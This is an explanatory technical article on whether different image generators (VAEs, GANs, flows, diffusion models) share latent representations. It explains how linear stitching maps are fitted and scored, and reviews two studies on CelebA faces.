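# Do different image generators learn similar latent representations? Linear maps between VAEs, GANs, flows and diffusion models

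## What is a latent space, and what would it mean for two image generators to share one?

An image generator is a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. Researchers call the list a latent code, and the space of all such lists is the generator's latent space. If each code holds 512 numbers, the space has 512 dimensions, and each point in it is one code. In a good face generator, nearby points produce similar faces, and moving steadily in one direction may change the pose or hair colour while leaving the rest mostly unchanged. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025) lists four properties that people tend to assume a latent space has: density (every point gives a sensible picture), smoothness (small steps give small changes), organisation (distance between codes tracks visible difference between pictures) and relevance (the code determines most of what appears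 in the picture).

The arrangement of codes in this space results from training, which starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step. Two generators trained separately on the same photographs might therefore end up with unrelated arrangements, or with much the same arrangement written in different coordinates. Good pictures from both do not show which has happened, because networks with similar outputs can have dissimilar internal representations, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*.

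Two studies directly examined whether image generators share a latent space. In *Comparing the latent space of generative models*, Asperti and Tonelli (2022) looked for a linear map, a fixed matrix that converts one model's code for a face into another model's code for the same face. They reported that such a map preserves most of the information between variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, two of the older kinds of generator. In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Badrinath, Bhalla and colleagues (2024) extended the search to normalizing flows and diffusion models. They had in mind the Platonic representation hypothesis, the conjecture that capable models of every kind converge on one representation of reality. Most of the generators in both studies were small and produced faces of 64 by 64 pixels. The field has since advanced, and Lu's textbook *Generative Models* (2026)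 describes diffusion models as the basis of today's best systems.

### How five kinds of generator work

The size of a code is informative mainly in comparison with the size of the image. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers in total.

A variational autoencoder (VAE), introduced by Kingma and Welling in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), joins two networks, an encoder that compresses a picture into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from the code. For each picture, the encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution with a mean μ and a spread σ for every coordinate, and training draws the code from it as z = μ + σε, where ε is fresh random noise. Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction error, usually the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, and a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far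 the distribution departs from a standard Gaussian (mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate). *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) explains that the second term is needed because a plain autoencoder leaves holes in its latent space, and a random code that lands in a hole decodes to nonsense. Squared error also makes VAE pictures blurry, because the average of several plausible pictures has a lower expected error than a sharp guess at one of them. The two VAEs of Asperti and Tonelli used 64 and 150 numbers per code, and the VAE of Badrinath and colleagues used 512, so the codes leave out much of the information in each picture.

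*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) proposed the vector-quantised VAE (VQ-VAE), which keeps the encoder and decoder but builds every code from a learned codebook of K vectors. The encoder produces a grid of vectors, and the model replaces each one with the nearest codebook entry before passing the grid to the decoder. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the gap between the encoder's vectors and the entries that replace them. Afterwards, the weights of the encoder and decoder stay fixed while a further network learns which combinations of entries make plausible pictures. An ordinary VAE uses a fixed Gaussian for this purpose. The VQ-VAE in the study by Badrinath and colleagues had codes of 768 numbers.

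A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its generator acts as a decoder, turning a random code, usually drawn from a Gaussian, into a picture. A second network, the discriminator, receives both photographs and generated pictures and outputs the probability D that a picture is a photograph. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))] and the generator G to decrease it, where x ranges over photographs and z over random codes. Training never pairs a particular photograph with a particular code, so a researcher who wants the code for a given face has to use GAN inversion, either searching for a code whose picture matches the face or training another network to predict codes from pictures. Asperti and Tonelli trained such a network on generated faces, because their codes are known. Their basic GAN used 64 numbers per code.

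A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible steps that turns Gaussian noise into a picture. Running the steps backwards encodes a picture, so the flow is its own encoder and each picture has exactly one code. Invertibility also lets training maximise the exact probability of the photographs, using log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|, where the last term corrects for the way the steps stretch and squeeze space. The two-term loss of a VAE corresponds only to a lower bound on that probability. Kingma and Dhariwal list exact codes among the merits of flows in *Glow* (2018), which introduced the flow design that Badrinath and colleagues later tested. However, a flow cannot compress. Its code for a 64-by-64 picture has 12,288 numbers, as many as the picture itself, and Shirvani notes that requiring invertible steps restricts the design and makes large pictures computationally demanding.

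Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Training adds varying amounts of Gaussian noise to photographs, and the network learns to predict the added noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a small part of the noise it predicts. The model has no trained encoder. Badrinath and colleagues used the noised photograph itself as the code, again 12,288 numbers, but acknowledged that diffusion models have no obvious latent space in the sense that the other families do.

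### The two latent spaces of StyleGAN

Even within one generator, it can be unclear which space to compare. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) described StyleGAN, a GAN with two latent spaces, Z and W. The random input, 512 numbers drawn from a fixed distribution, is a point in Z. An eight-layer mapping network turns it into a style vector, also of 512 numbers, in W. The style vector then sets the scale and offset of the internal features at every layer of the network that generates the image. Fresh noise at each layer determines small details such as the placement of single hairs, so a point in W determines a face except for such details.

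Karras and colleagues give a reason to expect straighter axes in W than in Z. Because codes in Z follow a fixed distribution, each kind of face has to take up a share of Z that matches its frequency in the training photographs. For example, the photographs might show men with short hair and women with hair of any length, but no men with long hair. If Z had one straight axis for sex and another for hair length, one corner would represent long-haired men, and random sampling would sometimes land there. Training therefore bends the axes until that corner disappears. Codes in W don't have to follow a fixed distribution, so the mapping network can straighten the axes again.

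Both studies of generators used W for StyleGAN. Asperti and Tonelli reasoned that no linear map could undo the eight layers between Z and W, so they do not expect the two spaces to be linearly related even inside a single trained model. If they are right, anyone who claims that two generators share a latent space needs to specify which space, and choosing W favours a linear match.

### Four strengths of "the same representation"

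Whether two models count as having the same representation depends on how much difference we ignore. In the table, a and b are the codes of one picture in two models, and the relation must hold for every picture without changing Q, M, c or f.

| Strength of sameness | Relation between the codes | What the relation preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Identical coordinates | b = a | Everything |
| Equal up to a rotation | b = Qa, with QᵀQ = I | Distances and angles |
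| Equal up to a linear map | b = Ma, or b = Ma + c | Straight lines, midpoints, flat boundaries |
| Equal up to any invertible map | b = f(a) | Only which picture is which |

Requiring identical coordinates would be too strict a test of whether two models share a latent space. Training doesn't fix the order in which a network stores its numbers, so two models could differ only in that the seventh number in one is the fortieth in the other. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, fed the internal values of one image classifier directly into the later layers of another, and the hybrid misclassified more than 99% of the test pictures.

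The second standard ignores reorderings, reflections and rotations of the axes, but requires distances and angles to match. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) defend it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, also allowing uniform rescaling. They observe that separately trained networks tend to agree on the directions in which their representations vary most, and that distances between examples carry useful information. A measure that ignores every invertible linear map discards this information, so it gives the same score to two networks that match only in their high-variance directions and to two that match only in their low-variance directions.

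A linear map can stretch one direction a hundredfold and flatten another, but it cannot bend a straight line. Klabunde and colleagues report the usual argument for this looser standard, which is that a network's next linear layer can absorb an invertible linear change to its internal values without changing the network's behaviour. The standard is also useful in practice for generators. If an invertible matrix connects two latent spaces, a direction that adds a smile in one corresponds to a single direction in the other, and a flat boundary between smiling and unsmiling faces stays flat.

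A perfect linear fit doesn't always show that two latent spaces are similar, though. Kornblith and colleagues prove that when each code holds at least as many numbers as there are pictures, a measure that ignores invertible linear maps gives every full-rank representation the same score. A matrix can then map the codes to any targets, provided that no code is a weighted sum of the others. So with a flow or a diffusion model as the source, a perfect fit on 12,288 pictures or fewer is not evidence of similarity, and only pictures left out of the fitting can test the map. Also, no invertible matrix connects a space of 150 dimensions with one of 512, so in practice the two studies use a weaker standard, a one-way map from each space to the other, and one direction may work better than the reverse.

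The last standard is very easy to meet. Suppose there are only four possible pictures: a face with or without a smile, and with or without a hat. Model A records the smile and then the hat, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Model B writes 1 in the first place when exactly one of the two features is present, and records the hat in the second place. The face with neither feature is (0, 0) in both models, and the smiling face without a hat is (1, 0) in both. The unsmiling face with a hat is (0, 1) in A and (1, 1) in B, while the smiling face with a hat is (1, 1) in A and (0, 1) in B. Neither code loses any information, and a four-line lookup table converts one into the other. But the smiling faces in B are at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them from the unsmiling ones. No linear map turns A's codes into B's, even with an added constant.

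Lookup tables of this kind exist for any two lossless codes of the same pictures, because one can decode with the first model and encode the result with the second. Lenc and Vedaldi point out that if a representation φ is invertible, the map φ′∘φ⁻¹ converts it into any other representation φ′, so the structure of the map is of interest and not only its existence. Two normalizing flows have such a lookup table between them even before training.

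### Why a match would be surprising

The training objectives give little reason to expect more than this. A VAE is trained to reconstruct photographs from compressed codes. A GAN's generator never sees a photograph and learns only from another network's feedback. A flow maximises an exact probability, and a diffusion model estimates noise. Where these objectives constrain the codes at all, they mostly push the overall distribution towards a Gaussian, without fixing what each direction represents. Converting one model's code to another's also means passing through a decoder and an encoder, both deep and nonlinear, which is why Asperti and Tonelli found it astonishing that a single matrix could replace them.

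The models do share some things, most importantly the photographs and, in most cases, the Gaussian. Asperti and Tonelli also limited their claim to models not designed to organise codes in a special way. They thought that conditioning, in which a model receives labels along with its pictures, and normalizing flows were likely to disturb the natural layout. Two years later, Badrinath and colleagues tested one of these doubtful cases by adding a flow.

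Asperti and Tonelli distinguish three types of comparison. Type 1 compares two training runs of the same model, which differ only by chance. They trained five copies of each of their models except StyleGAN, for which they had a single set of weights. Type 2 compares different models of one class, such as a basic VAE and the more elaborate Split-VAE, which have different architectures but a common objective. Type 3 compares models with different objectives, such as a VAE and a GAN. The cases get harder in that order. A match between two runs of one VAE could come from their shared architecture, whereas a match between a VAE and a GAN would suggest a cause in the photographs themselves. Badrinath and colleagues used five models that came from different code bases and cropped the photographs slightly differently, and every pairing of them except VAE with VQ-VAE belongs to Type 3.

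### The faces, and the origin of stitching

Nearly all of this work relies on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs that Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) assembled in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* for research on recognising facial features. *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018) counts 202,599 pictures of 10,177 people. Each picture has 40 yes-or-no labels for attributes such as smiling, male and heavy makeup. The generators in the two studies learned from the pictures without the labels, so researchers can use the labels afterwards to check whether a smile is preserved when an image is mapped from one model to another, which is hard to judge by comparing pixels.

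CelebA also limits what a match can prove, because aligned and cropped faces vary in far fewer ways than photographs in general. Badrinath and colleagues leave datasets with many classes of image to future work. Asperti and Tonelli's StyleGAN was trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 CelebA pictures at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so their comparisons with it reflect a difference in training data as well as in objective.

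The technique for testing a match, called stitching, is older than either study. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it for classifiers, using a small trained layer to join the early part of one network to the later part of another. The layer reduced the hybrids' error from more than 99% to between 43% and 65%, compared with 43% for the intact network. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) used stitching to test whether good networks have similar or incompatible internal representations. They kept the stitching layer simple because a powerful one could learn to convert any representation into any other. A stitched image generator uses a single linear map to join the encoder of one frozen model to the decoder of another.

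## How is a linear map between two frozen latent spaces fitted and scored?

Fitting a map requires two models with frozen weights and a set of pictures that both can encode. A researcher runs each picture through both encoders to get a source code a from the first model and a target code b from the second. Linear regression then finds the matrix M that brings the products Ma as close as possible to the codes b. To test M, the researcher encodes a new picture with the source model, multiplies the code by M and passes the result to the target model's decoder. If the decoder produces the same face, the map works for that picture.

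### The regression

Closeness here means squared distance. Numbering the pictures i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, least squares picks the matrix that minimises

Σᵢ ‖bᵢ − Maᵢ‖².

If the source codes form the rows of a table A and the target codes the rows of a table B, the solution is M = BᵀA(AᵀA)⁻¹, if the inverse exists. A computer can calculate M directly, without iterative training. Each row of M produces one number of the target code, so fitting a map into a 512-dimensional space is equivalent to fitting 512 separate regressions on the same inputs.

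Some maps also add a constant vector c, giving Ma + c, which helps when the codes are not centred on zero. Asperti and Tonelli left out the constant. Badrinath and colleagues used the Python library scikit-learn, whose ridge solver fits a constant by default, according to its *sklearn.linear_model.Ridge* page.

This small example uses four pictures to fit a linear map, without a constant term, between two-dimensional spaces. The last two columns give the mapped codes under least squares and under ridge regression, a variant explained below.

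| Source code | Target code | Least-squares map | Ridge map, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1.2, 0) | (−0.6, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −0.5) |
| (0, −1) | (1.4, 0) | (1.2, 0) | (0.6, 0) |

The first three pairs fit a quarter-turn anticlockwise, but the fourth target is too far from the origin. AᵀA is twice the identity matrix, and BᵀA has the columns (0, 2) and (−2.4, 0). Dividing by two gives the columns of M, (0, 1) and (−1.2, 0), which are the images of (1, 0) and (0, 1). A linear map without a constant sends opposite codes to opposite points, so it cannot match both −1 and 1.4. Least squares gives −1.2 and 1.2 instead.

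The remaining squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. A pure rotation would leave an error of 0.16 because it cannot stretch an axis. Adding the constant (0.1, 0) to the least-squares map would reduce the error to 0.04.

### Direct matching and task loss matching

This way of fitting is called direct matching because it compares the mapped codes with the target model's codes. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, contrast it with task loss matching, which trains the map to make the stitched network's final output good. They define both for image classifiers, where a good output is the correct label. For an image generator with decoder D, a natural equivalent would be to minimise Σᵢ ‖D(Maᵢ) − xᵢ‖², where xᵢ is the original picture. Because D is nonlinear, no formula gives the best map M, so M has to be trained step by step through the frozen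 decoder.

Task loss matching is convenient for generators because it needs no target codes and hence no target encoder. However, it does not constrain the mapped codes to stay near those the target model normally uses, and Balogh and Jelasity argue that this makes it a misleading measure of similarity. Both studies of image generators used direct matching. They fitted their maps without using the decoder, so the pictures it produces from mapped codes are a separate check on the fit.

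Researchers who stitch other networks use both methods. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found that minimising the squared error between internal values was enough to align language models of the same family. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) instead trained the map on outputs, so that the second network would behave like the first.

### More unknowns than equations

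Badrinath and colleagues fitted most of their maps on the first 9,000 pictures of CelebA's test split and tested them on 100 others. The regression is harder when the source latent code is larger. For each number in the target code, the 9,000 pictures give 9,000 equations, which have to determine 512 weights in a map from the VAE and 12,288 in a map from the flow.

In the second case, infinitely many matrices fit the training pairs perfectly, and most of them would do badly on a new picture. Ridge regression deals with this by adding a penalty on large weights. It minimises

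Σᵢ ‖bᵢ − Maᵢ‖² + α‖M‖²,

where ‖M‖² is the sum of all squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. The solution becomes M = BᵀA(AᵀA + αI)⁻¹, which always exists for a positive α. In the small example, a penalty of 2 turns AᵀA from 2I into 4I, and so halves every mapped code.

Badrinath and colleagues used ridge regression for every map that starts from the flow or the diffusion model, and plain least squares for the rest. They chose the penalties by hand.

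| Map | Weights in the matrix | Unknowns per target number | Ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE to GAN | 262,144 | 512 | None |
| VQ-VAE to flow | 9,437,184 | 768 | None |
| Diffusion to VAE | 6,291,456 | 12,288 | 100 |
| Diffusion to GAN | 6,291,456 | 12,288 | 2,000 |
| Diffusion to VQ-VAE | 9,437,184 | 12,288 | 5,000 |
| Diffusion to flow | 150,994,944 | 12,288 | 5,000 |
| Flow to VAE | 6,291,456 | 12,288 | 5,000 |
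| Flow to GAN | 6,291,456 | 12,288 | 50,000 |
| Flow to VQ-VAE | 9,437,184 | 12,288 | 50,000 |
| Flow to diffusion | 150,994,944 | 12,288 | 50,000 |

A map with 151 million weights is simple only in that it is linear. It has far more weights than the VAE-to-GAN map, so it is a less strict test.

Ridge regression shrinks the map most along directions in which the source codes vary little. Along each principal direction of those codes, it multiplies the least-squares map by s²/(s² + α), where α is the penalty and s² is the sum of the squared codes along that direction. The map barely changes where s² is much larger than α and shrinks towards zero where s² is much smaller. If all 12,288 numbers in a flow's code have variance 1, the average s² over the 9,000 directions that the training pictures span is about 12,288. A penalty of 50,000 then reduces the map along a direction with that average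 s² to about a fifth of its least-squares size. Heavy penalties therefore tend to move mapped codes towards the centre of the target space, where faces are probably more average.

Choosing α by hand can also bias the scores. Badrinath and colleagues do not state which pictures they used to judge the penalties. If they included the 100 test pictures, the test scores would look slightly too good. scikit-learn's *Linear Models* guide describes an automatic alternative, leave-one-out cross-validation, which picks the penalty that works best when each training picture is predicted by a map fitted to all the others.

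### Fitting a map with 150 unusual faces

Asperti and Tonelli asked how few pictures are enough to fit the map. Fitting a matrix without a constant term takes only as many independent pairs of latent codes as there are numbers in the source latent code. They proposed a "support set" of about 150 pictures, matching the 150 numbers in their Split-VAE's latent code.

To choose the pictures, they first ranked the coordinates of the Split-VAE's code by how much worse the reconstructions of many pictures became when they set each coordinate to zero, one at a time. The top 20 coordinates accounted for about 75% of the total effect. They kept the top seven because seven coordinates allow 2⁷ = 128 patterns of plus and minus signs, just under 150. For each pattern, they drew a random picture whose code had those signs and lay beyond a threshold distance from zero. Their published list contains 150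 pictures, all from the first 70,000 in CelebA because of memory limits.

The resulting faces are unusual, with extreme poses, hats, glasses and strange lighting. Two random pictures from the support set differ by a mean squared pixel error of 0.183, compared with 0.116 for two random CelebA pictures. Asperti and Tonelli wanted the points far apart for robustness, just as a line drawn through two points tilts less from a small error in one of them when they are far apart. But a relation that is only roughly linear might also deviate most from a straight line for unusual faces.

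When the Split-VAE is the source, using so few pairs also lets the matrix fit the support set perfectly, including any errors in the target codes, because there are 150 equations for 150 unknowns. The basic VAE and GAN have 64 numbers per code, which leaves more equations than unknowns.

Random pictures may work nearly as well. In *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces*, Lähner and Moeller joined separately trained autoencoders for handwritten digits. A linear map fitted on 100 random pairs of 50-number codes gave a test reconstruction error of 0.500, compared with 0.485 when fitted on the whole training set and 0.476 for an intact autoencoder. With 100 pairs, a rotation with a shift gave 0.551, and small nonlinear networks gave 0.673 or more because they had too few examples to learn a map that held for new digits. This is another practical reason to prefer a linear map, which is also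 a stricter test of similarity.

More recent methods need even fewer known pairs. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) started from five random pairs, used distances within each space to guess more pairs, and fitted a linear map to the guesses. This was enough to stitch together autoencoders trained from different starting weights. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) aligned pairs of identical image classifiers from 1,024 samples, in many cases without any known pairs. Both results suggest that the number of pairs is not the main obstacle, though neither involves generators with different training objectives.

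### Getting codes for a GAN

Direct matching needs a code from each model for every picture, but a GAN has no encoder to produce one. Badrinath and colleagues therefore used CelebA-Synthetic, a set of GAN-generated faces whose codes are already known. They encoded each face with the other model and fitted the regression to the pairs of codes, again using 9,000 pictures.

The GAN's codes are then exact, but the pictures come from the GAN itself, so faces that it rarely or never generates are missing from both the fitting and the test. The other encoders learned from photographs but have to process generated pictures. A score for a map to or from the GAN therefore describes a different and probably more uniform set of faces than a score for a map between the VAE and the flow.

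For their basic GAN, Asperti and Tonelli used their inversion network to obtain codes for real photographs, including those in the support set. The network was trained only on generated images, so it makes errors on photographs, and the regression treats the resulting codes as correct.

This problem was serious with StyleGAN. After inversion, StyleGAN rebuilt its own generated faces with a mean squared error of 0.026, but the error on the support set was 0.251, almost ten times as high. The rebuilt faces kept the pose, background and lighting of the originals but looked more conventional. Asperti and Tonelli then used gradient steps to search for better codes, which worked almost perfectly on generated faces but again failed on the support set. They concluded that StyleGAN could not produce the faces in the support set. A regression on such codes would have learned to convert unusual faces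 into ordinary ones, so for StyleGAN they too switched to generated pictures with known codes.

### Errors measured in the latent space

The most direct score is the latent error, which is the squared difference between the mapped code Ma and the target model's own code b, averaged over coordinates and test pictures. Direct matching minimises the same error on the training pictures.

Latent errors in different target spaces are not comparable because each space has its own scale. If we multiply all of a model's codes by 10 and divide them by 10 before decoding, the model produces the same pictures, but the latent error of every map into that space becomes 100 times larger.

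Asperti and Tonelli report a case where comparing latent errors is misleading, because the map with the smaller latent error had the larger picture error. They measured picture error as the mean squared error between the picture that the target decoder makes from the mapped code and the one it makes from the target code. The map from StyleGAN's W space to the Split-VAE had a latent error of about 0.45 and a picture error of 0.014. The map in the opposite direction had a latent error of about 0.029, roughly 15 times smaller, but a picture error of 0.076. The picture errors are not perfectly comparable either, since StyleGAN's pictures have far more pixels.

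A simple remedy is to divide the latent error by the variance of the target codes. A result of 0 then means the map is perfect, and 1 means it does no better than giving every picture the average code. Both studies report the error without this division. Asperti and Tonelli mention that the Split-VAE's codes have a standard deviation of 1, so an error of 0.45 means the map accounts for roughly half of their variance.

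Even after rescaling, the latent error weights all coordinates equally, including those that hardly affect the picture. If a map got the Split-VAE's 20 most important coordinates exactly right and set each of the other 130 to its average, its latent error would be about 130/150, or 0.87. That is a poor score, even though the decoder would have most of the information needed to reproduce the picture. Asperti and Tonelli tried weighting the coordinates by importance during fitting, but saw no significant improvement.

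### Errors measured in the pictures

Pixel error measures how much the stitched model's picture differs from a reference, pixel by pixel. Asperti and Tonelli report the mean squared error, while Badrinath and colleagues report its square root, so their numbers are on different scales. For example, the average squared error of 0.116 between two random CelebA pictures corresponds to a root error of 0.34.

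The score also depends on which image the stitched picture is compared with. Asperti and Tonelli compare it with the original photograph and give the source model's reconstruction error as a baseline. But the stitched picture comes from the target decoder, which may produce blurrier or sharper images than the source decoder. Isolating the map's error requires comparing the stitched picture with the target model's own reconstruction, as they did in the StyleGAN experiment.

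Pixel error also favours blurry pictures, which is why training on it makes VAE pictures blurry. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) to come closer to human judgment. LPIPS runs both pictures through a network pre-trained on another task, usually image classification. It normalises the internal values at several layers and adds up their squared differences, with weights that can be tuned to human judgments. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 judgments for this purpose, most of them on which of two distorted image patches was closer to an original.

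The LPIPS study used small patches to focus on low-level similarity and reduce the influence of what the picture shows. A low LPIPS score is therefore good evidence that textures and edges match, but weaker evidence that two faces belong to the same person. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) adds that the score depends on the network chosen and its calibration, so LPIPS values from different set-ups are not interchangeable.

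The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced, compares two whole sets of pictures. A classifier called Inception turns each picture into 2,048 numbers. For each set, FID takes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these numbers and computes

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is the squared distance between two Gaussians with those means and covariances. It is useful for checking whether a generator's pictures look realistic and varied as a group.

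FID has a basic flaw as a score for stitching because it compares sets of pictures rather than matched pairs. If a map turned every test face into the face of a different person in the test set, without repeats, FID would be exactly zero because the two sets would contain the same pictures, even though the map had failed on every face. FID may also not track the quality of individual pictures. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) describes cases in which changing a diffusion model's settings improves its individual pictures according to another score but makes FID worse.

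Small samples also make FID less reliable. In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that for Gaussian data the usual FID estimate has a bias that can grow as d²/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of pictures. They call 50,000 pictures the standard sample. *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* (2020) quotes advice from the inventors of FID to use more than 2,048. Badrinath and colleagues describe a test set of 100 pictures for all their maps. A covariance matrix estimated from 100 pictures can capture variation in at most 99 of the 2,048 feature dimensions.

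*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) found that the bias raises FID more for some models than for others, which can change their ranking. Two GANs with identical architectures swapped ranks as the sample size changed. FID values from 100 pictures are therefore a poor basis for ranking stitched models, particularly when the differences are small.

All of these scores need a baseline, because a strong decoder can produce a plausible face from almost any code. Badrinath and colleagues used a "random encoder", which assigns each picture a fixed list of 512 random Gaussian numbers. These codes contain no usable information about the picture, so a linear map with a constant term can do no better than predict something close to the average target code. A real encoder's score is evidence of a shared representation only if it beats this baseline.

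### Agreement between probes

Badrinath and colleagues trained linear probes to identify which features of a face the map preserves, since the picture scores don't show this. They trained one probe for each of CelebA's 40 attributes on the latent space of every model except the GAN. They used lasso regression, which resembles ridge regression but penalises the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares, and sets many of them to exactly zero. Each probe was trained on equal numbers of faces with and without the attribute and tested on 100 of each, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

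Probe agreement is the percentage of pictures for which a probe trained on the target space makes the same prediction from the target model's own code as from the code mapped from the source model. The predictions don't have to be correct, so a probe that predicted "smiling" for every code would reach 100% agreement under any map.

The change in probe accuracy is the difference between how often the same probe is right on the two kinds of code. A value near zero suggests that the map has preserved the attribute, but errors on different pictures can cancel out. Suppose a probe is right on 160 of 200 faces both before and after mapping, but the 40 mistakes in each case fall on entirely different faces. The change in accuracy is zero, although the predictions agree on only 120 faces, or 60%. The two probe scores are therefore most informative together, and only for attributes that the probe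 predicts well before mapping. With 200 test faces, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, so small changes could be due to chance.

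## Do stitched models rebuild the same picture?

How closely a stitched model reproduces a face depends on which generators it joins. Stitching two VAEs together gives a face almost the same as the original. Stitching a VAE and a GAN usually preserves the pose, colours and background but changes details. In the 2024 study, which used larger and more varied models, maps from the flow and the VQ-VAE worked well, while maps from the VAE and the diffusion model hardly worked.

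### Nine maps between small face generators

Asperti and Tonelli fitted linear maps between their basic VAE, their Split-VAE and their basic GAN in every direction, and also between separately trained copies of each model. The table shows their results, averaged over training runs. "Source model's own error" is the mean squared pixel error when the source model encodes and decodes a picture without any map. For the GAN, this includes the inversion network's errors. "Error after mapping" compares the original picture with the target decoder's output. The last column is calculated from their figures, as explained below.

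| Map | Latent error | Source model's own error | Error after mapping | Share of pixel variance accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE to VAE | 0.03 | 0.0073 | 0.0103 | 82% |
| VAE to Split-VAE | 0.72 | 0.0073 | 0.0105 | 82% |
| Split-VAE to Split-VAE | 0.20 | 0.0035 | 0.0067 | 88% |
| Split-VAE to VAE | 0.195 | 0.0035 | 0.0125 | 78% |
| VAE to GAN | 0.49 | 0.0073 | 0.0339 | 42% |
| Split-VAE to GAN | 0.63 | 0.0035 | 0.0388 | 33% |
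| GAN to VAE | 0.50 | 0.0284 | 0.0254 | 56% |
| GAN to Split-VAE | 0.86 | 0.0284 | 0.0275 | 53% |
| GAN to GAN | 0.43 | 0.0284 | 0.0335 | 42% |

The four maps between VAEs have picture errors of 0.0067 to 0.0125, while the five that involve a GAN have errors of 0.0254 to 0.0388. The map between two copies of the same GAN is worse than the map from the GAN to the VAE, so sharing a training objective doesn't explain the difference.

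The example pictures agree with the numerical results. Two separately trained Split-VAEs give almost identical faces. When the Split-VAE decodes a code from the basic VAE, the picture is sharper but not always closer to the original, because the basic VAE has discarded some information that the Split-VAE can only replace with a reasonable guess. Mapping from the GAN to the Split-VAE changes facial details somewhat, but the colours, pose and general appearance stay similar.

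### A stricter yardstick than two random faces

Asperti and Tonelli compare these errors with 0.116, the mean squared error between two random CelebA pictures. All nine errors are below 0.039, about a third of that. But 0.116 is a weak baseline, because a decoder that returned the average face for every code would also have a much lower error.

The size of that improvement follows from a standard identity. Let x and y be two random pictures, m the average picture and σ² the average squared distance of a picture from m. Then

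E‖x − y‖² = E‖x − m‖² + E‖y − m‖² = 2σ²,

because the cross term averages to zero when x and y are independent. Always answering with the average face therefore gives an error of σ² = 0.116/2 = 0.058. Dividing a map's picture error by 0.058 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the share of pixel variance that the stitched model accounts for. The VAE-to-VAE map scores 1 − 0.0103/0.058, or 82%, and the Split-VAE-to-GAN map scores only 33%.

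This baseline is harsh on GAN decoders, though. Given an uninformative code, a VAE tends to return something like the blurred average, with an error of about 0.058. A GAN returns a sharp face of someone else, and the wrong details raise the error to about 0.116. Measured against 0.116, the Split-VAE-to-GAN map would account for 67% of the variance. The fairest figure is probably somewhere in between, because a least-squares map pulls uncertain codes towards the average, which makes the GAN's faces more ordinary.

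The baseline also depends on which pictures Asperti and Tonelli used to measure the errors, which they do not state. Faces in the support set differ by 0.183 on average, so always answering with the set's average face would give an error of 0.0915. If they used that set, the VAE-to-VAE map would score 89% and the Split-VAE-to-GAN map 58%. However, a least-squares map from the Split-VAE's 150 numbers can fit 150 support pictures exactly, so its latent error on them should be zero. Asperti and Tonelli report latent errors from 0.195 to 0.63 for maps from the Split-VAE, so they must have either fitted these maps on more pictures or tested them on different ones. This makes the ordinary baseline of 0.058 more likely to be right.

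A map that accounts for a high share of pixel variance may still change the person's identity. Most of the Split-VAE's seven most informative coordinates change the brightness of all or part of the picture, sometimes along with hair colour, the direction of the light or a slight turn of the head. Two also seem to make the face look more female or more male. A map could get most of these features right and still produce a different person, and neither study used a face-recognition system to check for this.

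### How much of the loss comes from the map?

A stitched picture can be poor because the map is poor, the source model's code lacks information, or the target model cannot reproduce the photograph even without stitching. Comparing the errors in the table helps separate these causes.

Much of the error in maps into the GAN exists before any mapping. The GAN reproduces photographs with an error of 0.0284 when it uses its own inversion network. Replacing that network with the basic VAE's encoder and a linear map raises the error by 0.0055, to 0.0339. Using the Split-VAE's encoder instead adds 0.0104. The VAE-to-VAE map adds 0.0030 to the VAE's own error of 0.0073. Mapping from a VAE to the GAN therefore adds more error than mapping between two VAEs, but the gap is much smaller than the gap in raw picture error.

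The Split-VAE is the better encoder, so its poorer match with the GAN needs another explanation. Architecture may be the reason, since Asperti and Tonelli gave the basic VAE's decoder the same structure as the GAN's generator to isolate the effect of the training objective, while the Split-VAE has a more elaborate design. The fitting may also be the reason, since a map fitted only to the support set would have reproduced the errors in the GAN's codes.

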